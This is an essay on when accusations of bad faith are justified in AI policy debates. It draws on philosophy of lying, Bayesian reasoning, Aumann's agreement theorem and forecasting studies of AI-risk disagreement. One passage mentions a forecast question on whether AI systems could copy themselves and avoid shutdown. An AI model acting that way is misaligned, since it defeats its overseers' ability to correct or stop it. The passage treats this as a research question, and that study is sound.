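# When is it warranted to accuse an opposing side of bad faith? Motives and evidence in AI policy disputes

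## What a charge of bad faith says, and who makes it in AI policy

A person acts in bad faith when the reasons they give are not their real reasons. In the usual example, a company sends a negotiator to meet a union. She listens, asks for figures and proposes another meeting, but her employer has already decided to concede nothing and wants only to keep the union talking until its strike fund runs out. Even if everything she says is true, the talks are a sham, because by taking part she presents herself as seeking an agreement when she is there to stall.

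Accusations of bad faith are common in disputes over artificial intelligence policy, where people argue about how fast companies should build more capable AI systems and what limits governments should set. People who warn of catastrophe are accused of having something to sell, and people who oppose regulation are accused of being paid to oppose it. Both are motive attributions, meaning claims about why someone said or did something, and they are hard to check because nobody can observe another person's motives directly.

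### Bad faith and its relatives

Lying is closely related to bad faith, but either can occur without the other. On the most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a lie is a statement by someone who does not believe it and who intends somebody else to believe it. To show that someone lied, an accuser therefore has to identify a particular statement and show that the speaker did not believe it at the time and wanted others to believe it. The union in the sham negotiation may never catch the negotiator in a lie. Conversely, a negotiator who badly wants a settlement and enters talks in good faith still lies if she says that two per cent is her limit when it is three. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, complains that moral philosophers have argued so long over whether lying is worse than merely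 misleading that they have overlooked the broader category of dishonest speech, which need not involve a lie. The sham negotiation belongs in that broader category.

To charge an opponent with honest error, an accuser has to show only that a claim is wrong. A charge of bad faith concerns motive, so proof that the opponent was wrong does little to support it. People who have made an honest error usually drop it when someone points it out.

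Motivated reasoning is harder to tell apart from bad faith. The person reaches the conclusion they want while sincerely believing that the evidence led there. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lies and the lying entrepreneurs who tell them*, from a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes how overconfidence and self-serving bias often lead founders to unrealistic views of their companies' chances. Such a founder misleads investors while believing what she tells them. One rough test is to imagine what she would tell a friend in private, with nothing at stake. A motivated reasoner would repeat what she told the investors, while a liar would give a different answer. To show motivated reasoning, an accuser needs a pattern, such as errors that all favor the person's preferred conclusion or a habit of checking only unwelcome evidence.

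Hypocrisy is breaking a standard that one urges on others. To prove it, an accuser needs to show only the standard and the breach, and the hypocrite may still believe in the standard completely. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does, so a shareholding or a salary is enough to establish it. Ill will is a wish to harm, and it can exist without bad faith, just as bad faith can exist without ill will. Zack Davis's essay "Assume Bad Faith" contrasts a uniformed soldier who shoots at the enemy, who means harm but hides nothing, with a soldier who acts in bad faith by waving a white flag and then firing. A campaigner acts in bad faith but means well if she inflates a danger because she thinks the true figure would not stir people to protect themselves.

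### Whether it has to be conscious

Everyday usage mostly assumes that people acting in bad faith know it. Merriam-Webster's general definition is a lack of honesty in dealing with others, and its legal definition starts from intentional deception. The stock examples, such as the negotiator and the soldier with the flag, all involve someone who knows they are being deceptive. Those who want to keep the term for deliberate misrepresentation can also point to the phrase "good-faith mistake", which would cover very little if every biased judgement counted as bad faith. On their view, good faith limits how people pursue their aims. Two sides in a negotiation can each seek the best deal for themselves, without trying to help the other discover the truth, and still bargain in good faith.

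The best-known case for the opposite view among people who argue about AI risk is Ben Hoffman's *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017). Hoffman had been criticising organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. He was replying to Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Soares had sharply distinguished ill intentions from actions that merely turn out badly. He had written that in small, high-trust communities almost everyone is almost always trying to do what they believe is good, and that spreading doubt about this does damage.

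Hoffman argues that a firm can end up making false claims without anyone in it deciding to deceive. A firm might test its advertising by showing two versions to different customers, keeping the one that sells more, writing a new rival to the winner, and repeating, without ever asking why the winner works. This procedure selects for sales and has no step that selects for truth. Since most possible claims are false, Hoffman argues, the firm will end up making false ones. Its intent, in his sense, is whatever the procedure optimises, and outsiders can see that without knowing what anyone in the firm is thinking. When organisations assured him that they had never held a secret meeting and agreed to lie, he thought this was irrelevant. He also argued that crediting someone with an honest intent to inform is itself a claim that needs support.

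Hoffman's argument works well for organisations, where several people often revise public statements repeatedly for effect. It proves less than Hoffman suggests about how often the resulting statements are false. Advertisers do not choose claims at random from everything they could say, and true claims are often the easiest to maintain once customers, rivals and regulators start checking. An observer also cannot infer the disposition from a misleading statement alone, because a misinformed speaker could say the same thing. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to see whether the statement changes with the evidence or with the reward. Someone could also accept the whole mechanism and still refuse to call it bad faith. Hoffman himself says that acting in bad faith does not make anyone intrinsically a bad person, but few people accused of it will hear it that way.

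### "Scam" and "lie": the exchange of 2019

That difficulty became acute in July 2019, when Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, published "The AI Timelines Scam". "Timelines" are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive. Taylor opened with an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would bring AGI sooner. A colleague of hers had called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. She argued that short timelines attract funding, and that researchers deflected the critic Gary Marcus by telling him to offer a solution of his own or to use the proper channels. Towards the end, she attributed most of this to deception that people hide from themselves rather than to conscious lying. But she still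 used the word "scam" and wrote that people were "being duped into believing a lie".

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in the comments. He wrote that if he called Taylor a liar who was trying to scam her readers, and then retreated to saying that she probably had some bias, like everyone, she would be offended. He thought her post made the same retreat. Taylor replied that she did not know how conscious the fraudster Bernie Madoff had been of lying, but she did know that he ran a pyramid scheme.

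Alexander set out his position at length in "Against Lie Inflation". *Notes on honesty*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises his main argument: if dishonesty comes to include sloppy and mistaken thinking, people can no longer talk precisely about deliberate deception. Alexander worried that people who will listen to a suggestion that they are biased turn defensive when someone calls them liars. He also expected people to apply the broad definition selectively. Everyone reasons with some bias, so each camp could call its opponents liars and treat bias in its friends as an ordinary human failing.

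A narrow definition of lying also has drawbacks. Ruby Bloom, who took part in the same debate, described a former workplace where staff told clients that a product already had features it lacked, and that other customers were happily using them. He thought his colleagues told themselves that this was not lying. If the definition depends on what speakers consciously think, people can escape the charge by not thinking about whether they are being honest. Hoffman pointed out that Alexander had himself used the word more broadly in a 2014 essay, when he called a politician's misuse of a voting statistic a lie with no evidence about what the politician believed. Alexander's later *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* does keep to the narrow sense, with odd results. It discusses a Fox News story whose headline reported Senator Rand Paul's claim of statistical fraud in states that Donald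 Trump lost. Paul did make the claim, so the story is technically true, and readers could be badly misled about an election without anyone at Fox having lied.

Alexander has the stronger argument about the wording. Madoff is a poor parallel because investigators could establish from the accounts that he ran a pyramid scheme, whatever he intended. Taylor had no comparable records. She had pressures and telling anecdotes, which make distortion likely but don't show how large it was or whose forecasts it affected. Her underlying complaint still holds without the word "scam", and Hoffman (2019) came close to saying so that same month in *Alarm fatigue vs systematic critique*, arguing that accusations of blatant lying suit the rare bad actor, while motivated reasoning that spreads from person to person needs criticism of procedures and concepts.

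Two later pieces of evidence bear on Taylor's example. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion of the large AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, includes one participant's recollection of a confidential talk in 2018. The speakers, whom the funder treated as something like senior advisers, took short timelines seriously and insisted on secrecy. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get into and miss the part about risk. This is one person's memory, and the participant could not name the speakers. If it is accurate, some people in that period hid their belief in short timelines, whereas Taylor suspected people of exaggerating how short timelines were. The second piece of evidence is *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Alexander's current blog, which puts the timelines now under serious discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A 2019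 forecast of "within 20 years" therefore no longer looks extravagant, though this doesn't show that the people who made such forecasts were sincere, since someone can also say true things for money.

### The parties and their charges

Three camps make most of the accusations. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares them using one manifesto from each, which is a small sample but enough to outline their positions. The first camp fears extinction, and its text is MIRI's statement of the problem. MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity and calls for an international halt or strict controls. It is at the far end of a broader group, safety advocates, who believe advanced AI poses severe risks and seek regulation, slower development or a stop. The second camp, the accelerationists, want AI developed fast and oppose most new restrictions.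 Their text is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem and casts regulators and sceptics as obstacles. The third camp distrusts both. Its text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with the harm that AI does now to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a technology outright.

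With three camps, alliances shift from question to question. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong essay from 2023, illustrates this with that year's Munk Debate on whether AI is an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it is. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, who expects great benefits and sees the dangers as engineering problems, and Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that AI could threaten humanity in the near term and worried about lost jobs and disinformation. The essay attributes their alliance to sincere beliefs that overlap on this one question, though an audience might suspect opportunism. A commenter noted that the three-camp scheme leaves out the heads of the leading AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who publicly call the technology dangerous but still build it, and who face charges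 of bad faith from every side.

The three standard charges against safety advocates are hype, distraction and regulatory capture. The first is that they talk up the dangers of AI because a terrifying product sounds like a powerful one, and they or their backers sell it. The second is that they talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm that AI companies are already doing. The third is that the companies among them try to shut out competitors by asking for rules that only large firms can afford to follow. David Sacks alleged this of Anthropic in 2025, while he was the White House's adviser on AI.

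Two more charges are aimed at accelerationists and the industry. One is paid denial, the claim that opponents of regulation dismiss risks they know are real because their income depends on doing so. The other is profit before safety, the claim that companies profess concern about risk but set it aside whenever it would reduce sales or slow them down.

Several of these charges have a milder form that concerns only effects. In the 2023 essay, the distraction charge is that talk of extinction harms society by crowding out nearer problems, and the author adds that both sides are arguing in good faith. This charge can be right even if every safety advocate is sincere. It becomes a charge of bad faith only when someone adds that crowding out those problems is the purpose.

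### Discounting, asking, accusing

People can act on a suspicion about motive in three ways, which require very different amounts of evidence. Privately discounting what a speaker says requires the least. For example, a listener may give less weight to an AI executive's praise of his own product's safety record. The conflict of interest is reason enough, since the listener can easily reverse her judgement later and a mistake does the executive little harm. The discount applies only to claims she has to take on trust, not to arguments she can check for herself.

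Asking about a motive requires a little more, namely some reason to think the answer matters. It is fair to ask a lobbyist, "Would you still support this rule if it bound your own company?", and a sincere lobbyist may have a good reply. But wording and setting can turn a question into an accusation. Someone who asks "Who is paying you to say that?" in front of an audience is making an accusation and should have the evidence for one.

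A public accusation needs evidence that fits bad faith clearly better than it fits error or motivated reasoning. How strong that evidence must be depends on how much harm a false accusation does compared with leaving a true one unspoken. If it does nine times as much, accusing makes sense only above 90 per cent confidence, the point at which the expected harms balance (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the two mistakes were equally bad, anything over 50 per cent would be enough. Soares and Hoffman disagree largely about this ratio. Soares regards the expectation of good intentions as a public good that accusers use up. Hoffman replies that a community which waits for unambiguous proof leaves itself open to manipulation and should expect more of it. One commenter on Hoffman's essay argued for requiring strong evidence because accusations of bad faith are especially attractive, since people can make them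 on sparse evidence and still persuade. The commenter preferred to argue about the facts in dispute, and in private where possible. Hoffman granted part of this, and said he wanted to avoid an outcome in which a community turns on the individuals who said misleading things, replaces them with people who have better records, and leaves the incentives unchanged.

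## How much an incentive or a stubborn disagreement proves

Critics of AI companies often point out that an executive who warns about AI may profit from the warning. People in every camp also suspect bad faith when an opponent has heard all the arguments and still won't change his mind. In both cases, people infer a motive from behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much support each inference has.

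The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A 20 per cent chance that someone is insincere is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To take account of new evidence, an observer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is insincere than if they are sincere:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if insincere) / P(evidence if sincere)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however damning the evidence looks.

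### An invented company

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI company is insincere about danger, meaning that its executives would talk up the risks for commercial gain without believing in them. The company then warns that its next model could be dangerous. The observer thinks an insincere company would have a 60 per cent chance of issuing such a warning, because it makes the product sound powerful. She thinks a sincere company would have a 50 per cent chance, because some sincere executives would keep quiet for fear of scaring customers. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so the odds of insincerity rise from 0.25 to 0.3, and the probability rises from 20 to 23 per cent.

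Later a document leaks, and she judges that it is 20 times more likely to exist if the company is insincere. Her odds that the company is insincere rise from 0.3 to 6, which is a probability of 86 per cent.

"They profit from saying it" is weak evidence of bad faith because it explains why an insincere company would issue the warning but doesn't show how often a sincere one would. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of how often insincere companies issue the warning to how often sincere ones do. If sincere companies issue it half the time, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every insincere company issues it. An observer who starts with a 20 per cent probability that the company is insincere could then raise it to at most 33 per cent.

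The same reasoning applies to accelerationists. When a venture capitalist with money in AI firms says that regulation would do harm, his stake is weak evidence of bad faith, because an investor who sincerely expected AI to do enormous good would also have bought the shares and opposed rules that slowed it down. His stake may be a result of his belief. Likewise, people who fear AI are the ones who apply for jobs at organisations that warn about it.

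The stake belongs in the starting figure. Insincerity is presumably more common among people with something to sell, which might be why the observer began at 20 per cent rather than 5. Having counted the stake there, she can't count it again when the company speaks. She also can't multiply the odds by 1.2 for an executive's salary, again for his shares and again for his bonus, because these are all one stake. Moving her from 20 per cent to above 80 would take 16 independent pieces of evidence of that strength.

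If the company says nothing, her figures give a likelihood ratio of 40/50, so she should lower her probability of insincerity to 17 per cent. Some critics would call a warning hype and silence a cover-up. Either response could be evidence of insincerity, but not both, because critics who would become more suspicious whatever the company did should have been more suspicious to begin with.

Observers who start in different places also end in different places:

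| Starting probability of insincerity | After the warning | After the document as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 56% |
| 20% | 23% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 96% |

A supporter and a critic of the company can therefore both reason correctly from the same leaked document and still disagree about whether it proves the company insincere. The ratio of 20 is also open to dispute. It might come from a guess that 20 per cent of insincere companies, and 1 per cent of sincere ones, would produce such a document. If cynical jokes are common in office chat and the figure for sincere companies is 5 per cent, the ratio falls to 4, and the middle observer ends up 55 per cent confident that the company is insincere, instead of 86 per cent.

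### How sure an accuser has to be

Call the probability of bad faith p, the cost of a false charge F and the cost of leaving a true charge unmade M. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and keeping quiet has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as

p > F / (F + M)

If a false charge does four times as much damage as a missed one, the threshold for accusing is 80 per cent. In the nine-to-one case described earlier, it is 90 per cent. An observer who has seen the document puts the probability that the charge is true at 86 per cent, so she may accuse under the first ratio but should hold back under the second. If she has seen only the warning, the probability is 23 per cent, and she could justify a public charge only if missing a true one did more than three times as much damage as making a false one.

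A false charge of bad faith most obviously harms the accused, who may lose his job or his reputation and has no easy way to prove what he believes. It can also harm other people. If legislators ignore a true warning because someone has wrongly dismissed it as marketing, the public stays exposed to the danger. If an accelerationist is right that some rule would delay useful medicines, but is ignored because he was falsely accused of being a paid advocate, patients wait longer. When actual bad faith goes unchallenged, it harms the people who go on trusting the deceiver, including voters, officials and investors, as well as honest competitors who lose ground to him.

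The accuser bears very little of this, and can gain followers from a false charge about as easily as from a true one. Someone who considers only the harm to themselves will accuse too readily, so F and M have to include the harm to everyone. Their ratio also varies from case to case. A large company can hire lawyers and reply in the press more easily than a junior researcher can, which is a reason to require more certainty before accusing the researcher. When a possible deception concerns a dangerous product, M is larger and the threshold is lower. Finally, p is only the accuser's estimate, and it can be wrong because everyone sometimes misjudges motives.

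### Why a bad motive does not make a claim false

Even if the invented company issued its warning only to impress investors, its model might still be dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for one popular version of it. He read his essay of that title to the Oxford Socratic Club, whose *Socratic Digest* printed it in June 1944, according to SuperSummary's *God in the Dock*.

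Lewis imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. In the passage Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis insists that the only way to find out whether the man is right is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself". Studying the man's wishes will never show it. If the sum is wrong, one may then ask what psychological causes led to the error. Lewis complained that people had started to skip the first step, assuming an opponent was wrong and going straight to explaining how he had become so silly.

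Lewis's advice is good when listeners can check the claim for themselves. An argument that AI progress will continue because chips are getting cheaper is no weaker when a chip salesman makes it, because the listener can look up the prices. But in AI policy, people often ask to be believed about things that outsiders cannot check.

In those cases motive properly counts, and the same rule shows how much. Suppose that a tester reports finding no dangerous abilities in a model, and that a listener had thought this as likely as not. A disinterested tester might make that report 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, a ratio of 9.5, which takes the listener from 50 to 90 per cent. A company testing its own product might also make the report 95 per cent of the time when it is true, but 60 per cent of the time when it is false. The ratio is then about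 1.6, and the listener reaches only 61 per cent. (These figures are invented too.)

A motive can reduce the weight of someone's word to nothing, but it makes their word evidence for the opposite only if they are more likely to make the claim when it is false. A company's self-interested assurance that its model is safe is therefore no evidence that the model is dangerous. Discounting for motive applies to both camps. The secretive organisation in Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay was asking people to take its word, and so is any company that cites unpublished safety tests to try to stop a rule.

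### Aumann's theorem

A disagreement that outlasts every argument might seem to be stronger evidence of bad faith than an incentive is, because a well-known theorem appears to rule out such disagreement among honest people. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have learned different things. Having the same priors means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

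He illustrates the result with two people and a coin that may be biased in either direction. Both start by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, the figures are harder to interpret and one exchange may not be enough, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising their figures until the two match.

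To prove this, let P stand for everything that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person may know more than P, but her probability for the event must be q1 whatever else she might have learned consistent with P, because otherwise q1 would not be common knowledge. Averaging over those possibilities gives q1 as the probability of the event given P alone. The same reasoning for the second person gives q2. Because the two share a prior, they must assign the same probability to the event given P, so q1 and q2 are equal.

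Two people can know each other's probabilities exactly and still disagree. In Aumann's example, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. They can go on differing because the second person isn't sure that the first knows her probability.

The theorem requires a shared prior, common knowledge and correct calculation. It also requires honesty, since Aumann notes that announcing the figures makes them common knowledge only if the two people trust each other. When a disagreement lasts, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which. Aumann offered explanations other than dishonesty. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, and thought this might count as evidence against shared priors. He wrote that each might instead suspect the other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky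 had suggested to him that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant, which would be motivated reasoning.

### Are disagreements honest?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) look for the condition that fails in ordinary life and argue that relaxing most of the conditions makes little difference. In their example, John and Mary both see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to favor her own glimpse just because it was hers, and if one of them has better eyesight, both should give that person's impression more weight. This still holds if they are only fairly sure of each other's honesty, because a small doubt can support only a small difference of opinion. It also holds for various kinds of imperfect reasoner.

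In an honest exchange, if Mary says that the car is three years old, she also shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next guess will be higher or lower than hers. In real arguments people can nearly always predict this, which suggests that they aren't making full use of the information in each other's opinions.

A difference in priors does allow lasting disagreement. Cowen and Hanson think the differences that matter most in practice come from people assuming, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people readily criticise this habit in others, for instance in a judge who won't step aside from a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest because people break a standard that they hold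 others to. They think people generally believe what they say and that self-deception hides the double standard from them, so the charge is mainly one of motivated reasoning, with some hypocrisy, rather than lying.

The charge also applies to nearly everyone. Cowen and Hanson call a person "meta-rational" if they seek only the truth, understand the theory of disagreement and live up to the standards they apply to others. If one in ten thousand of two billion people were meta-rational, and each person had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of meta-rational people should by now have recognised each other and stopped having dishonest disagreements. Apart from cults and fans, Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pair. They extend the charge to academics who accept the theory, and warn readers that nobody has much reason to think themselves an exception.

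If almost everybody is dishonest in Cowen and Hanson's sense, an opponent's stubbornness gives little support for accusing him in particular, because it doesn't distinguish him from anyone else, including the accuser. In "Assume Bad Faith", Davis also applies the disagreement argument to people in general.

A stubborn disagreement may also be honest because the two sides differ over more than facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements by whether the disputed premise is definitional, factual, causal or moral. Aumann's theorem covers only probabilities, so two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about regulation because they care about different things. Cowen and Hanson accept that disagreements about values can be honest.

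For factual questions, a common reply is that people's priors can differ for reasons other than self-flattery. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on what groups should do when their members judge a risky action differently, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. Cowen and Hanson answer that genes could not encode separate opinions on all the subjects people argue about. That is true, but a few broad attitudes, such as how quickly one expects the world to change, could still produce a very large disagreement about AI.

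Private evidence could also explain a stubborn disagreement. Some people at AI companies have seen results that they aren't allowed to discuss. Cowen and Hanson would say that an outsider doesn't need to see the results, because the insider's opinion already summarises them. But that works only if the outsider trusts the insider to state that opinion honestly, and *Unilateralist's Curse* points out that the obstacles to sharing data can also keep people's honest estimates from becoming common knowledge. Two camps that suspect each other of bad faith may therefore learn nothing from each other's opinions, and each may then take the continuing disagreement as confirmation of its suspicion.

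A last reply is that nobody has the time or ability to work through all the evidence. Cowen and Hanson think people who know their own limits should give more weight to what others conclude. But they admit that when those others disagree, there are many ways to define a middle position, and they offer no general method.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people to explore why they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records of prediction, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were worried about AI, and came recommended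 by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

For eight weeks the participants read, debated online, and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

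| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After all that work, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Some of the small movement in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

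Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the two sides having misunderstood each other, since each could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

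More of the gap came from expectations about the longer term. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Their disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

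The most useful result for anyone thinking of accusing an opponent is that sincere people seem to change their minds only rarely. The participants earned an hourly rate whatever they concluded, and the published account keeps them anonymous, so they had little to gain by pretending. If sincere opponents hold out nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio for holding out as evidence of bad faith cannot exceed 1.11, and an observer who starts with a 20 per cent probability of bad faith ends with no more than 22 per cent. The nine in ten is a guess, and this study probably makes sincere people look more stubborn than they are, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed and the sceptics had already been through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments. Still, scientists in other fields report something similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed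 people who had worked with their opponents, and about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said, in effect, "it's complicated".

None of this rules out motivated reasoning among the participants. Seven of nine sceptics said they would not change their forecasts at all if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups largely did not trust each other's analyses, which fits the pattern Cowen and Hanson describe. But one sceptic gave a more ordinary explanation. The researchers' arguments had not convinced him so far, so whether he should follow them would depend on why they had changed their minds.

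Readers also raised motives in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Another thought the concerned side relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with the past, and anyone doing that has to explain why the future will be different. The second explanation accounts for the same behaviour without any bias, and alternatives like this usually make it hard to infer motives from a position.

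Later results have favored the concerned side on the pace of AI, though not clearly on the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to resolve from the institute's 2022 tournament. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while domain experts had given them 24.6 per cent. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much existential risk they expected.

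The Forecasting Research Institute has since followed a larger panel, whose forecasts have been converging. It asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference by about half. In the institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62 per cent. This is a different panel, and these outcomes are much milder than extinction, so the 2023 gap may not have narrowed. But the superforecasters, who made up most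 of the sceptics in 2023, have raised their estimates of AI's importance as the systems improved, and people paid to play AI down would have had little reason to do that.

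## Experiments on how well people judge motives

People judge whether an opponent is insincere partly by what they think the opponent wants. Psychologists have tested these impressions, usually by asking people on both sides of a conflict about their own and each other's motives and comparing the answers. They have also tested how well people tell lies from truths, and how much attacking a person's motives makes that person's claim less convincing. The participants were mostly students, online volunteers and ordinary voters rather than people who argue about AI professionally, so applying the results to AI policy takes some guesswork.

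### Worse motives for people who disagree

Reeder, Pryor and colleagues (2005), in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, asked people about the motives behind the Iraq war. Opponents of the war saw more selfish motives than supporters did. The bias also appeared when people rated ordinary citizens' motives for their views on the war and on other issues such as abortion and gay marriage. A press article quoted in Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?* describes the bias as identical on both sides. People thought those who agreed with them acted on principle and those who disagreed acted from narrow self-interest.

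If one group thinks a decision was selfish and another thinks it was principled, at least one of them is wrong, but comparing their opinions can't show which. It shows only that people's opinions of a policy correlate with, and may affect, their opinions of the motives behind it.

Reeder and colleagues also found that the bias was mostly confined to people highly involved in the issue. Nearly everyone who publishes accusations about AI policy is highly involved in it, and the general public may be less suspicious. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults from September 2026. Only 26 per cent thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, and about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll doesn't show whether the 26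 per cent are right. It also covered only one of the standard charges, so it doesn't show what the public thinks of accelerationists' motives.

### Love, hate and a $12 bonus

The best-known experiments on opponents' motives are in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014). Waytz and colleagues first asked 285 Democrats and Republicans what drives a party when it clashes with its rival. Each participant rated either their own party or the other one on six motives, using a scale from 1 to 7. Three motives concerned warmth towards the party's own members, such as compassion, and three concerned hostility to the other side, such as hatred. The researchers then asked 497 Israelis, and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, why many people on each side supported bombing or rocket fire, this time using a scale from 1 to 4.

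| Who judged | Whose motives | Love of own group | Hate of other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Democrats and Republicans | Other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Every group credited itself with more love than hate and its opponent with more hate than love, though for Palestinians the difference in how they rated themselves was very small. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same asymmetry when they repeated the party experiment with 635 American partisans and then with another 641, 500 of whom they tested again three months later. With other factors set aside, the asymmetry explained between 26 and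 32 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 23 per cent in the original experiment.

It is less clear that anyone was mistaken. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" for a tendency in people's answers and say explicitly that they do not mean error. Groups may describe themselves too kindly, in which case part of the gap comes from self-flattery rather than unfair judgement of opponents. One comparison in the table counts especially against the view that people are simply too cynical. Israelis rated hatred as a motive for Palestinians at 3.27, and Palestinians rated it at 3.29 for their own side. Judged by Palestinians' own answers, Israelis were right about hatred but underestimated love as a motive. Someone who accuses an AI company of wanting to frighten people into buying its products might likewise be right that the company wants sales but wrong to conclude that it has no real fear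 of the technology.

In their last study, Waytz and colleagues had 331 Democrats and Republicans rate how much love and hate motivated the other party, and told about half of them that the most accurate participant would get a $12 bonus. People not offered the bonus rated hate at 5.27 and love at 3.89 on average. Those offered it rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, which reverses the usual pattern. They were also somewhat more optimistic about reaching agreement, though not detectably more willing to negotiate.

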